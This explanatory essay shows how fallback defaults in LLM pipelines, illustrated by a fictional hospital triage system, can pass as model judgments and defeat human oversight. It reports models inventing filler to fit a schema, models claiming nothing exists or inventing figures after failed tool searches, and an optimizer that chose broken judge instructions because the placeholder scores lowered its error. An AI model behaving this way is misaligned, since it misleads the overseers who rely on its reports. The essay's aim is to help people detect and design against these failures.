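# Telling Model Judgments Apart from Default-Filled Placeholders in Human Oversight

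## What a default-filled placeholder is and why approving one defeats oversight

In many AI systems, a model reads a case and recommends a decision, and a human overseer approves, changes or rejects the recommendation. The software that displays the recommendation requires it in a fixed form, with named fields that hold particular kinds of value. When the model's output is missing or does not fit the form, the software often fills the fields with defaults, which are values a programmer chose in advance. A default is one kind of placeholder, a value that fills a field without resting on any assessment of the case. A model judgment is a value the model produced by working on the case. A placeholder and a model judgment can look identical on the screen, and an overseer who confuses them may approve a recommendation that no model produced.

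A fictional hospital receives 1,000 referral letters a day from family doctors. An assistant built on a large language model reads each letter and returns an urgency level, a one-line reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A nurse approves or changes the result, and the booking office schedules the patient's appointment based on the final result.

Real systems come close to the fictional hospital's. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, had 23 models sort 20 constructed referrals into five categories, from "emergency" (a specialist should see the patient within a day) to "routine" (within 12 months). All 2,760 calls returned a usable answer, so failed outputs need not be common. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) prints an output form much like the hospital's, with a label,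 a confidence level and a sentence or two of reasoning. Unlike the hospital's form, it also has a field for marking the information as insufficient.

### One letter, from model to screen

The 412th letter of the day is four pages long. It describes a 71-year-old with new headaches, pain on chewing and blurred vision in one eye. Together, these symptoms suggest an inflammation of the arteries that can blind a patient within days.

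The hospital's programmer has written a schema, a machine-readable description of the form the output must take. Urgency must be one of a few permitted words, the reason must be text, and the confidence must be a number from 0 to 1. The software sends the schema to the model along with the letter.

Developers cap how much text a model may produce per request. On letter 412, the model uses nearly all of this allowance working through the four pages, and its answer breaks off after the opening bracket and half a field name. The program doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that a truncated answer arrives as a successful response, with a "max_tokens" marker to show why the text stopped. The guide advises adding a notice telling the reader that the output is incomplete, but the hospital's programmer never wrote code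 to read the marker.

The fragment then reaches the validator, the software that checks an output against the schema and acts when the check fails. The validator correctly rejects the fragment and triggers a retry. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) describes a typical loop in which the program resends the request with the error message attached, up to three more times. Retries fix many outputs, and pipelines need them, since more than a quarter of the attempts in Verma's data failed the check. But they do little for letter 412, because each retry sends the same long letter under the same cap.

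After the last attempt the programmer's fallback code runs. It builds a complete record: "routine", "no concerning features identified", 0.5. All three values satisfy the schema, since "routine" is a permitted word and 0.5 lies between 0 and 1. The database stores them in the same columns as every other record, the error message goes into a technical log that the nurse never opens, and the screen shows this:

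| Letter | Urgency | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | Routine | Knee osteoarthritis, no signs of inflammation | 0.86 |
| 412 | Routine | No concerning features identified | 0.5 |
| 413 | Semi-urgent | Recurrent gout, poorly controlled on current treatment | 0.74 |

A reader can't reliably tell that the entry for 412 is a placeholder from its slightly vague reason and round confidence number, because models also write vague reasons and round numbers. The wording "no concerning features identified" is also misleading, because it implies that a search finished and found nothing, when no search reached a result.

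### Four origins of a value

The word "routine" in the urgency field can have four different histories.

For letter 411, the category is a model judgment. The model chose it after reading about the knee. It may have chosen badly, but the choice depended on the letter, so a different letter could have produced a different category.

It can also be a repaired judgment, which the software changed so that it would pass validation. The change counts as a repair only if it preserves the model's meaning. Pydantic, a widely used validation library for Python, by default turns the text "42" into the number 42, which loses nothing, as Pydantic's *Fields* shows. Other changes are riskier. In the software behind *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), one model grades the outputs of others, and when a grade is unreadable, the software searches the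 text for any of the permitted labels. A similar search on referral letters could extract "routine" from a sentence warning that the patient should not wait for a routine appointment.

For letter 412, the word is a software default that the fallback code would have written whether the letter described a sprained ankle or a heart attack. Defaults can also enter without a rejection or retry. If a programmer using Pydantic gives a field a default value, the field becomes optional, and an output that omits it passes the check. Pydantic does not validate the default unless the programmer asks for that, so a default of "twelve" for a whole-number age goes through. JSON Schema's *Annotations*, part of the documentation for a common schema language, explains that a missing value is usually treated as if the default value were present. (The validation step itself does not fill anything in.) That convention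 suits a setting such as the number of results per page, but it is wrong for urgency, because a letter that nobody has assessed is very different from one assessed as routine.

Published research code shows that the default value a programmer picks affects how easily it can be mistaken for a model's judgment. In *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), a model scores texts from 1 to 5, and the software enters a neutral 3 after up to three failed attempts to get a valid answer. That 3 looks the same as one the model chose. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a program that enters the choice "GREEN" after repeated failures and records the error and the default in a reason field. A person who reads both fields will understand what happened, but code that uses only the choice will treat it as real. The model in the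 main experiments never triggered this default. As a last resort, if its search for a label fails, the grading software in *Evaluating LLM Safety* enters "unknown", a confidence of 0.0 and no reasoning, which would be hard to mistake for a grade. This default was never needed in 72,620 graded outputs.

The last possibility is model-made filler, a placeholder the model writes because the form requires an answer it does not have. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes a feature that makes a model's output follow a schema, in which developers must mark every field as required. The guide warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, so it may invent content when the input is unrelated. If someone scans a parking invoice into the referral queue, the model may well assign it an urgency. Sometimes the instructions explicitly require filler. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents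 that conduct online medical consultations, a second model records how urgently the agent told the patient to seek care, and it must write "outpatient_soon" when it cannot infer this. Filler satisfies the validator, so no rejected output or error message reveals it. A software default, by contrast, passes through a known line of code, where a programmer could record its use.

### Why engineers fill the gap

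Engineers have good reasons for using defaults. The booking software sorts patients by urgency and cannot sort a blank. Without a fallback, one unreadable output might halt the batch and delay the other 999 letters, or letter 412 might drop out of the queue and no nurse would see it. A wrong "routine" at least puts the patient on a list that a person looks at.

The stakes are higher where software acts on physical equipment. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes language models that help restore electricity after an outage. If the model's choice of plan is missing or invalid, a fixed formula chooses instead. It adds to each candidate plan's score for the load and critical customers restored, subtracts for voltage and line-loading violations, and selects the plan with the highest score. The stated purpose, which seems reasonable, is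 to keep malformed output from directly affecting the restoration. Unlike the hospital's code, the formula assesses the case by other means, so its result is not a placeholder. An operator who took that result for the model's reasoning would still be wrong about its source.

So the case for having some fallback is strong, but the case for one that looks like an answer is much weaker. The booking software needs a value in the field, but it can work even if the nurse knows that the value didn't come from reading the letter. Aalto University's *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, a course page for programmers, recommends designing the fallback before anything fails and warns that a policy that sounds helpful can still introduce "silent failures or misleading defaults".

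### What approval adds

The hospital asks a nurse to approve each record because two checks should catch more errors than one. The model judges each record first, then the nurse does, and a patient is harmed only if both are wrong.

Suppose the model marks one urgent letter in 20 as routine, and the nurse catches half of those mistakes. One urgent letter in 40 then gets past both. The fallback code marks every urgent letter it handles as routine, so if the nurse again catches half, one in two gets through, which is 20 times the rate for letters the model handles.

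Half may be too pessimistic. The letters a model gets wrong are probably harder than average, while an output can break off on a letter whose urgency any nurse would recognise at once, as with 412. But a nurse who works from the record alone will catch these cases only by luck, because nothing in the record came from the letter. A nurse who reads the letter properly and overrules the default has made the first assessment of that patient, which is valuable, but it gives the hospital only one check where it believes it has two.

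A doubtful "routine" also doesn't stand out much. When Roberts compared the four rheumatologists who set the reference answers, any two of them chose the same category for the same referral only 68% of the time. A nurse who would have said "semi-urgent" therefore has good reason to attribute the difference to ordinary disagreement and approve what appears to be the model's view. That approval then misleads auditors, who will see a recommendation and a human approval in the record and count the case as one on which the model and the nurse agreed.

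### Automation bias

People who work with automated advice tend to follow it instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA about decision aids like those pilots use, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors, both of which have occurred in experiments. A person makes a commission error by following automated advice without verifying it or despite contradictory information. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it.

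A single default can also lead to both commission and omission errors. If the nurse books letter 412 as routine because the urgency field reads "routine", even though the letter is one click away, that is a commission error. If the nurse does not look for warning signs because the reason field lists none, that is an omission error.

Calling this laziness would be unfair. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the word "complacency" for such behaviour. They distinguish compliance, acting on a warning, from reliance, taking no action because the system indicates that all is well. Reliance can be rational. When a tool flags most real problems, users correctly learn that an unflagged case is unlikely to have one, and they search less. The nurse learned this from thousands of letters on which the model found nothing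 because there was nothing to find. The lesson fails for letter 412 because the warning is missing due to a length limit, so its absence carries no information about the patient.

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) recounts that Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output. That awareness might lead the nurse to doubt the model's judgment of letter 412, but it would not reveal that the model never made one.

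## Finding where outputs are filled in, and how often

The hospital's programmer knows about the fallback code that wrote "routine" for letter 412. Other parts of the software can also insert or change a value, often without logging it, so the hospital has to find them before it can count its placeholders. An auditor first reads the code, then feeds the system broken outputs and checks what appears on the nurse's screen, and finally counts the defaults on real letters.

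### Where values can enter

A value can enter or change at seven points between the model and the nurse: the parser, type conversion, schema defaults, exhausted retries, a substitute model, the database column and the screen formatting.

The parser extracts the fields from the model's text. Developers usually ask for JSON, a format that lists named values between braces, but models often add text before or after it, so many parsers are lenient. The software in *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which models cooperate on a bomb-defusal video game, repairs small formatting errors by approximate matching and gives no error signal when the repair succeeds. One parser in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), a study of models that exchange estimates, accepts the first whole number from 1 to 100 in the text, so it can misread an output, as a search for permitted labels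 can.

A strict parser can cause the opposite problem by discarding a real judgment. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system for clinical questions in which one model chooses which specialist model handles each case. The choosing model often wrapped its JSON in a code fence, the triple backticks that mark a block of code. The parser could not read fenced text, so the software silently ignored the choice and sent the case down a preset route.

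Type conversion can lose a value as well as change it. Pydantic's standard settings, which Verma used, ignore fields that the schema does not mention. If a model writes "urgency_level" where the schema expects "urgency", Pydantic drops the answer and treats "urgency" as missing, and a schema default may then fill it. Something similar happened in *LLMAP* (2025), a route planner that uses a model to extract a traveller's preferences. A small model returned the wrong field names with template text in them, and the software substituted presets, including equal weights of 0.5 for quality and distance. A traveller who wanted the best places at any distance would have received a route that gave distance as much weight as quality.

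Searching the schema for the word "default" will miss some defaults, because some programming languages supply their own. A C# example in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide sets each text field to an empty string at the start and leaves a yes/no field unset, which C# treats as "false". A hospital field called "warning signs present" would therefore read "false" if nothing filled it.

Letter 412 received the default after its retries ran out, but the inserted value need not be a constant. When a request fails, the software in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* reuses the model's previous estimate, so the failure looks like an unchanged estimate. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a system for identifying rare diseases, substitutes a stub ranking of diseases when the diagnosing model fails, so a clinician would see an ordered list whether or not the model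 had failed.

A substitute model assesses the case, so its answer is a model judgment, but the nurse may be relying on experience with a different model. Anthropic offers a feature that reruns a refused request on another of its models within the same call and names the model that answered. According to *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, the software records which model produced each output. The auditor should check that the hospital's code keeps the model's name.

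The last two points are easy to miss because they lie outside the code that calls the model. A database column can have a default, which the database fills in whenever a program saves a new record without that field. A drop-down list with nothing selected usually displays its first option, so if "Routine" comes first, an empty urgency field looks as though the model chose "Routine".

### Testing with broken outputs

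Reading code shows what each part can do, but the parts interact, so the auditor needs to run the whole system. In a test copy, the auditor replaces the model with a stand-in, a small program that returns prepared text. The stand-in assesses nothing, so any value on the screen that was not in the prepared text came from the software. For each fault, the auditor saves the prepared text, the database record, the log entries and a picture of the nurse's screen.

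The first prepared output should be valid and contain distinctive values, to confirm that the screen displays what a model writes. The table shows how the fictional hospital's test might go. The stand-in returns the same text on every retry.

| Prepared output | What the software does | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: urgent, "new visual loss", 0.37 | Saves it | Urgent, "New visual loss", 0.37 |
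| The same answer inside a code fence | Rejects it four times, then runs the fallback | Routine, "No concerning features identified", 0.5 |
| The same answer, cut off halfway | Rejects it four times, then runs the fallback | Routine, "No concerning features identified", 0.5 |
| An empty response | Skips validation and saves an empty record, in which the database fills the urgency column | Routine, no reason, no confidence |
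| The valid answer with "urgency_level" as the field name | Drops the unknown field and applies a schema default | Routine, "New visual loss", 0.37 |

The last row is particularly dangerous because the model wrote the reason and confidence, which makes the false urgency beside them more believable, and because no retry or error occurs. The code fence case also matters because the hospital had a correct assessment of an urgent patient and replaced it with a default.

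The test should include empty and refused responses because real services return them without an error. Anthropic explains that a refusal arrives as a normal successful response. A model also sometimes returns no content in a response marked as completed normally. Cruz and Rey-Blanco saw blank outputs about 3.8% of the time in their worst run. In *CausalOdyssey*, the developers discovered that one missing setting had silently sent the model's text to a separate "thinking" field and left the response field empty.

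Many providers now offer constrained decoding, which blocks any next piece of text that would break the schema. It prevents many formatting failures, but it would not have helped with letter 412. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* states that the output matches the schema only if the model does not refuse and the response is not cut short. Anthropic's guide lists the same exceptions and adds that capitalization may differ from the schema without warning. If "Urgent review" is a permitted label, the model may return "Urgent Review", and a validator that requires an exact match will reject a correct answer. Anthropic's feature also does not support numerical limits, so the hospital's validator would still have to check that confidence is between 0 and 1.

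Once the auditor has found the places where outputs are filled in, the hospital can count how often each one fills in an output. The software in *AutoManifold* (2026), which uses models to design ways of plotting data, records whether a fallback ran and why, so a simple search can count the fallbacks. The hospital's old records have no such field, but it could search them for the exact combination of "routine", "no concerning features identified" and 0.5. This would miss defaults from the database and might include a few records that a model wrote.

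### When a tool returns a misleading answer

Before they answer, some assistants look up information in another program through its API. Suppose the hospital's model searches the patient's history for a diagnosis, but the records system uses a different term for it and returns nothing. The model may then write "no relevant history". The urgency level it assigns is still a model judgment, but that judgment is based on a failed search, and the output passes every check in the hospital's software.

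*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often commercial APIs behave like this. In its opening example, a search for people with the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" found none, but the service still reported success. Writing the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200" produced 160,884 results, the same number as a search with no size filter, because the service had ignored the filter.

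Their test is based on that comparison. They sent each service one request without a given filter, one with a valid value for it and one with a plausible mistake. If the mistaken request returned the same result as the request without the filter, the service had discarded the filter. If it returned nothing while the valid request returned something, the service had not recognized the value. They scored 219 such mistakes on services from 27 vendors.

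The outcome depended on where the vendor had stated the rule. When the schema contained the rule in machine-checkable form, all 111 mistakes that the service could not interpret produced an explicit error. When the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 such mistakes failed silently. This happened because all requests went through an intermediary called Monid, whose validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, and a validator can enforce only what the schema contains.

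Models rarely caught the problem. The tool returned no results in 94 test conversations, and the model tried a different value in only 11 of them (12%), never finding the right one. The models told the user that nothing existed in 41% of cases and invented a figure in 12%, although most answers included some hedging. Listing the permitted values in the schema cut the error behind these failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

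The difference between 111 of 111 and 44 of 61 is too large to be chance. The 12% figure is less general because it comes from one vendor's service, and the same experiment on two other vendors produced no false empty results. The authors disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, and they tested only cheap, read-only services available through it.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found similar behaviour in 11 of 15 public research APIs. They also describe a check that auditors can use. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not should equal the total. If it does not, the returned counts do not answer the query. Without any check, seven models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of faulty cases. Warning them about a failed check reduced this only to 70.1%. When the software withheld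 the suspect number, the rate fell to 1.7%, mostly because the models then answered that they could not determine the count.

### How often outputs fail validation

Verma's study, cited earlier on retries, gives the most detailed data on failed outputs. In August 2026, Verma ran nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic through a three-step task: identify the people and things in a question, gather facts about them, and write an answer. The questions came from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge set, and FinanceBench, which covers company finances. Each prompt stated the schema, and a run ended without an answer if all four attempts at a step failed.

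Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, or 28.2%. The rate varied enormously between models.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Commonest cause | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence | 24 of 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence | 0 of 82 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Returned the schema instead of an answer | 0 of 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text too long | 0 of 50 |
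| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong format | 1 of 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong format | 0 of 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text too long | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong format | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong format | 0 of 82 |

Another 200 runs with looser schemas all finished, bringing the total to 948 of 973. Retries therefore fixed most failures, so the share of unfinished runs is a much better guide to the number of placeholders than the share of failed attempts.

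A single validity rate also doesn't show why outputs failed. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed at similar rates, but each would need a different fix. Sonnet 4.6 mostly ran slightly over length limits. For example, it wrote between 251 and 315 characters in a field that allowed 250. When Verma checked the same stored outputs against looser limits, failures fell from 28 to 10.

One failure can also hide another. Code fences accounted for 681 failures, but only 48.0% of those outputs were valid once Verma removed the fence. Nearly all the rest contained text over a length limit, which the validator had not reported because the fence had stopped it from parsing the output.

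This helps explain why Haiku 4.5 left 24 runs unfinished. The prompt prohibited code fences, but all 475 of the model's first attempts had one. In 23 of the 24 steps that ran out of attempts, the first two outputs had fences, and the error messages mentioned only unreadable JSON. The third output had no fence but was too long, so the model received its first error message about length. The fourth and final output was also too long. The remaining step also ended with an output over a length limit. A clearer first error message might have helped, but Verma did not test that.

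The study has important limits. Verma worked alone, wrote both the schemas and the program that sorted the failures, and checked the sorting by hand. In a blind check, Verma and the program agreed on only 69 of 100 failures, although the validator's records supported the program's sorting in the disputed cases. Verma did not test constrained decoding or check whether valid answers were correct. Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and the overall failure rate without Haiku 4.5 is 9.3%. Anthropic now offers Haiku 5.5, so the rate for Haiku 4.5 may be out of date.

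Other data show the same concentration of failures. Zhou and Chan (2026), in *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*, sent 15,552 requests to models from three families and recorded 523 unreadable outputs and 100 that broke the schema, about 4% of the total. Most combinations of model family and output format had almost no failures. Llama models using a compressed format met the requirements only 53.4% of the time, which implies about 600 failures from that combination alone. An average from another system is therefore a weak guide to the failure rate in the hospital's system.

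### Placeholders per day

Still, the hospital needs a rough figure until it has its own. About 2.5% of Verma's runs (25 of 973) did not finish. At that rate, 25 of the hospital's 1,000 daily letters would end with a default. If 10% of letters are urgent, and urgent letters fail as often as the others, two or three urgent patients a day would appear on the nurse's screen as "routine".

If the model marks one urgent letter in 20 as routine, as assumed earlier, its own mistakes would add about five urgent letters marked routine each day. Defaults would affect only 2.5% of letters but account for about a third of the urgent letters that appear as routine.

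The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Each of Verma's runs had up to three steps that could fail. The rate per step was 25 in 2,896, which would give about nine placeholders a day if the hospital's assistant makes one request per letter. Haiku 4.5's rate per step would give about 50.

A clean trial does not prove that the problem is absent. Opus 4.8 finished all 84 of its runs, but a system that fails 3% of the time would still have roughly a one-in-13 chance of doing that. The hospital would need about 3,000 letters in a row without a default, or three days' worth, to be reasonably confident that it has no more than one placeholder a day. Even that assumes failures are spread evenly. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, the average share of carried-forward estimates was at most 3.18% in any condition of one task, but the share reached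 37.87% in a single trial. The hospital should therefore keep counting, particularly after it changes the model or the schema.

The number of urgent patients affected may be higher than two or three, because long and complex letters may fail more often. A complicated letter gives the model more to work through and report, so it is more likely to reach a length limit. This is an inference, and none of these studies tested it on referral letters. Verma's results offer some indirect support. Opus 4.8 failed on 10.9% of attempts at the finance questions and 1.2% of attempts at the general ones, and the three GPT-5.6 models also did worse on finance. However, Sonnet 5 did about equally well on both, and the two sets of questions differ in much more than length.

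If urgent letters failed at twice the average rate, five urgent patients a day would appear as routine, even if the total stayed at 25. Urgent letters could also fail less often than average, since a doctor who is worried about a patient may write only three lines and ask for an appointment tomorrow. The hospital can find out by having a nurse read every letter that received a default, then comparing the length and true urgency of those letters with the rest.

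## Deciding what to do when an output is missing or invalid

For letter 412, the hospital's software retried the request and then inserted a default. The programmer could instead have made it stop with an error, repair the fragment, drop the field that failed, return nothing, or send the letter to the nurse without a recommendation.

Several of these options are one-word settings in common software. Guardrails AI publishes a library of validators, and the programmer sets what each validator does when an output fails. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* gives the results for a toxic-language validator that receives the text "damn you!":

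| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| exception | The program gets an error |
| reask | The model gets the error message and tries again |
| fix | The program gets "you!" |
| filter | The program gets the output without the failed field |
| refrain | The program gets an empty response |
| noop | The program gets "damn you!" and the library logs the failure |

According to Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, "noop" applies if the programmer chooses nothing, so invalid text goes through unless someone decides otherwise.

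### Stopping with an error

An error prevents a made-up value from reaching the nurse, but if nothing handles it, the whole batch may stop and the nurse may see no letters. The hospital can avoid this by handling errors one letter at a time, so that if letter 412 fails, the other 999 continue. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends errors over automatic fixes for complex applications, because the program can then respond differently to each kind of failure.

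Instructor, a library that turns model outputs into structured records, would have caught the fault in letter 412. It raises a specific error when an output reaches its length limit, as Instructor's *error handling* shows. If all retries fail, the final error contains every failed attempt and the model's raw text, according to Instructor's *retry mechanisms*. A programmer can still catch that error and write "routine", but only by deliberately adding code.

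Stopping is a good choice if someone will see the error and deal with that letter, but not if the error only goes to a log that nobody reads.

The checks can also fail to run, for example because of a network fault. Mend's *Error handling* explains that Mend's guardrail library then lets the request continue by default and returns "enforcement_triggered=False". OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes the same default for OpenAI's guardrail library, which returns "tripwire_triggered=False". Both companies call this "fail-safe", although it keeps the service running by letting unchecked text through. The "False" is a placeholder that looks the same as the result of a check that ran and found nothing. Mend also returns "execution_failed=True", so a program that reads this field can tell the two apart. Both libraries have a strict mode that raises an error instead, and a hospital that relies on such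 checks should turn it on. A hospital using Mend should also change a second setting, because Mend's *Enforcement* states that even a detected violation raises no error by default.

### Retrying

If a retry succeeds, the nurse sees a model judgment and needs no warning. In Verma's data, a later attempt succeeded in 679 of the 704 steps where the first failed (96%). Every retry included the error message, so the data do not show how much the message helped.

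Retrying mostly takes time and computing. Haiku 4.5 used 9.36 attempts for each three-step run it completed, about three times the minimum. Requests can also multiply by accident. Instructor has a "max_retries" setting for invalid outputs, and the software that contacts the model provider has a setting with the same name for network failures. A programmer who sets both to 2 allows up to three attempts with up to three network requests each, or nine requests for one letter. Nine requests will still usually cost less than several minutes of a nurse's time.

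A retry is most useful when something changes between attempts. For letter 412, the software should have raised the length limit. For other failures, the error message should name every problem. In Verma's data, 32% of the retry messages omitted at least one problem because of code fences. The software should also limit the number of retries, partly because repeated retries may lead a model to add filler just to pass the check.

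Preventing the first failure is better still, but the programmer needs to confirm that the prevention is active. Spring AI, a framework for Java applications, has a switch that asks the model provider to enforce the schema. *Self-Correcting Structured Output in Spring AI 2.0* (Tzolov, 2026) explains that if the connected model does not support this, the framework silently ignores the switch and puts the schema in the prompt instead. A second switch checks the output and makes up to three attempts by default. Neither switch has any effect with a custom converter that does not supply a schema. An ignored switch is less dangerous than a silent default, since Spring AI still raises an error when it cannot parse an output, but failures may be more common than the programmer expects.

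### Repairing

Some invalid outputs can be repaired without changing the model's answer. In Verma's data, removing code fences would have raised the share of valid first attempts from 75.7% to 85.8% without another request to a model, and the nurse would see exactly what the model wrote.

Trimming text to fit a length limit is much riskier. Suppose a reason ends with "no visual loss until this morning". If the software cuts the last three words, the nurse reads "no visual loss". A repair is defensible only if it could not change the nurse's decision. The software should keep the original so an auditor can check this.

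Failure statistics can also miss outputs that were repaired. In one of Guardrails AI's examples, a validator finds a name and an email address in a text. Under "noop", the library leaves the text unchanged and sets the "validation_passed" field to false. Under "fix", it replaces both details with labels and sets the field to true, because the field describes the repaired text. An auditor who counted failures from this field would therefore miss every successful repair. Guardrails AI also keeps a history of failed validations, which is a better source for the count.

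### Dropping a field or returning nothing

The "filter" setting removes the failed field and keeps the rest. Pydantic's *conditional and logical schemas* describes a similar option, "omit", which drops a failed field without raising an error. If the hospital dropped an invalid urgency level, the nurse would still see the reason and the confidence score, and the urgency level would be blank unless a database default filled it afterwards.

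A record with missing fields may affect the nurse's decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients who might have any of three conditions. For some patients, the AI predicted certain conditions and displayed "the model defers to you" for the others. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment for the withheld conditions 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean this. Dropping a field is therefore reasonable for a minor detail, such as the referring clinic's name, but not for urgency or a list of warning signs.

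Returning nothing avoids the partial record, but a blank can go unnoticed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an evaluation in which one model scored other models' answers. The scoring model refused to score two of the six safety questions, and the software averaged the other four without indicating that any were missing. The developers fixed this by displaying how many questions were scored and how many were refused.

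Leaving out invalid outputs can change a statistic substantially. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often models that judge safety reverse their verdicts after a rewrite. One model returned unreadable output in 153 of 735 comparisons. Its reversal rate was 7.6% with these left out and 26.6% with each counted as a reversal. A hospital that leaves failed letters out of its accuracy figures has the same problem, so it should report the number of failed letters beside those figures. It also needs to keep each blank letter on a list that someone works through.

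### Inserting a default

Libraries make defaults easy to insert. The TypeScript validation library Zod has a ".catch()" option that returns a preset value when validation fails for any reason. A guide hosted by Mintlify shows that the option leaves the value's type unchanged, so later code receives ordinary text with no sign of its origin. Pydantic's *handling defaults and custom errors* describes a similar setting, "on_error='default'".

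The nurse sees a complete record, and the immediate cost is close to zero. The later cost depends on the value the programmer picks.

A **neutral default**, such as the middle of a scale, can make a broken system look accurate because it is often close to the average correct answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype in which one model rated code from 1 to 5 while another rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to those of human reviewers. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder string. The first model then returned text without any ratings, and the software entered a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the model's real ratings were. The system selected the broken instructions as the best version, and only a human audit caught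 the mistake.

Filling in the **most common value** is right more often than filling in any other single value. At the hospital that value is "routine", and its errors all affect patients who need to be seen sooner. Wahi also describes software that converted reviewers' decisions on contract clauses into labels. When a certain piece of text was missing, the software entered "non-violative", even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It gave that label to a contract that lacked required tax clauses. An automated optimizer then treated a model's correct objection as an error and deleted the tax rules from the model's instructions.

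A **cautious default** such as "urgent" avoids leaving a sick patient on the routine list, but it is still misleading if it looks like a finding. A nurse who sees "urgent" on a letter about a sprained ankle may search for a danger that no model reported, or may give the patient an appointment that someone else needs. Adding 25 defaults a day to about 100 urgent letters would make roughly one in five entries on the urgent list a default. The nurse might learn to take "urgent" less seriously, which would harm the patients whose letters the model correctly marked urgent.

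The hospital can treat unassessed letters cautiously without inventing a finding. The software behind *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* counts its "unknown" grades as safety failures. Similarly, the hospital could put unassessed letters at the top of the nurse's list and display "not assessed" in the urgency field. If the booking software can sort only by certain permitted words, the programmer can store "urgent" in a separate field that the software does not show the nurse as a recommendation.

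### Sending the letter to a person

The nurse can also receive the letter with no recommendation and a notice that the model did not assess it. If reading each letter takes six minutes, 25 letters a day take two and a half hours.

The notice may affect the nurse, but not necessarily for the worse. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people classified images that a model had handed over to them. Those who knew about the handover but did not see the model's prediction were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for people who knew nothing about the model. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. This is more encouraging than Jabbour and colleagues' result, perhaps because people saw none of the model's advice instead of part of it. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison is weak,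 but it slightly favours withholding the whole recommendation over withholding one field.

The notice should also give the reason, such as "The model's answer was cut off", so the nurse knows that the failure was technical and doesn't indicate how ill the patient is.

Manual reading works only while failures are rare. If the model provider had an outage, reading all 1,000 letters would take 100 hours. The hospital would then need a way to decide which letters to read first, such as the urgency the family doctor wrote on the referral. The doctor has seen the patient, so that rating is much better than a constant default value.

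### When a default costs less than a manual read

The choice between a default and a manual read depends on four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the nurse approves the default.
- *p* is the chance that the default is harmfully wrong.
- *L* is the loss when the nurse approves a harmfully wrong default, expressed in minutes of staff time.
- *h* is the time for a manual read.

Filling in has an expected cost of *q* × *p* × *L* per letter, and a manual read costs *h*, so filling in is cheaper only if *p* is less than *h* / (*q* × *L*).

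Suppose *h* is 6 minutes, *q* is 0.8 and *L* is 500 minutes. The limit is then 6 / (0.8 × 500), or 1.5%. If 10% of letters are urgent, a default of "routine" is harmfully wrong 10% of the time, far above the limit. Each default would lose 40 minutes on average, while reading the letter takes six.

All of these inputs are guesses, but the hospital can measure most of them. It can find *h* by timing nurses and *p* by having a nurse read the letters that received defaults. To estimate *q*, it can mix known placeholders into ordinary cases and count how many the nurses approve. If nurses caught half of the wrong defaults, as assumed earlier, *q* would be 0.5 and the limit would rise to 2.4%, still well below 10%.

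The loss is the hardest to estimate because it requires expressing harm to a patient in minutes of staff time. Five hundred minutes is little more than a day of work, which is surely too low for a patient who goes blind. At 5,000 minutes, the limit falls to 0.15%.

The cautious default, "urgent", also does badly. It would be wrong for 90% of letters, so it would save time over a manual read only if each false "urgent" wasted less than about eight minutes. An unnecessary specialist appointment probably wastes more than that.

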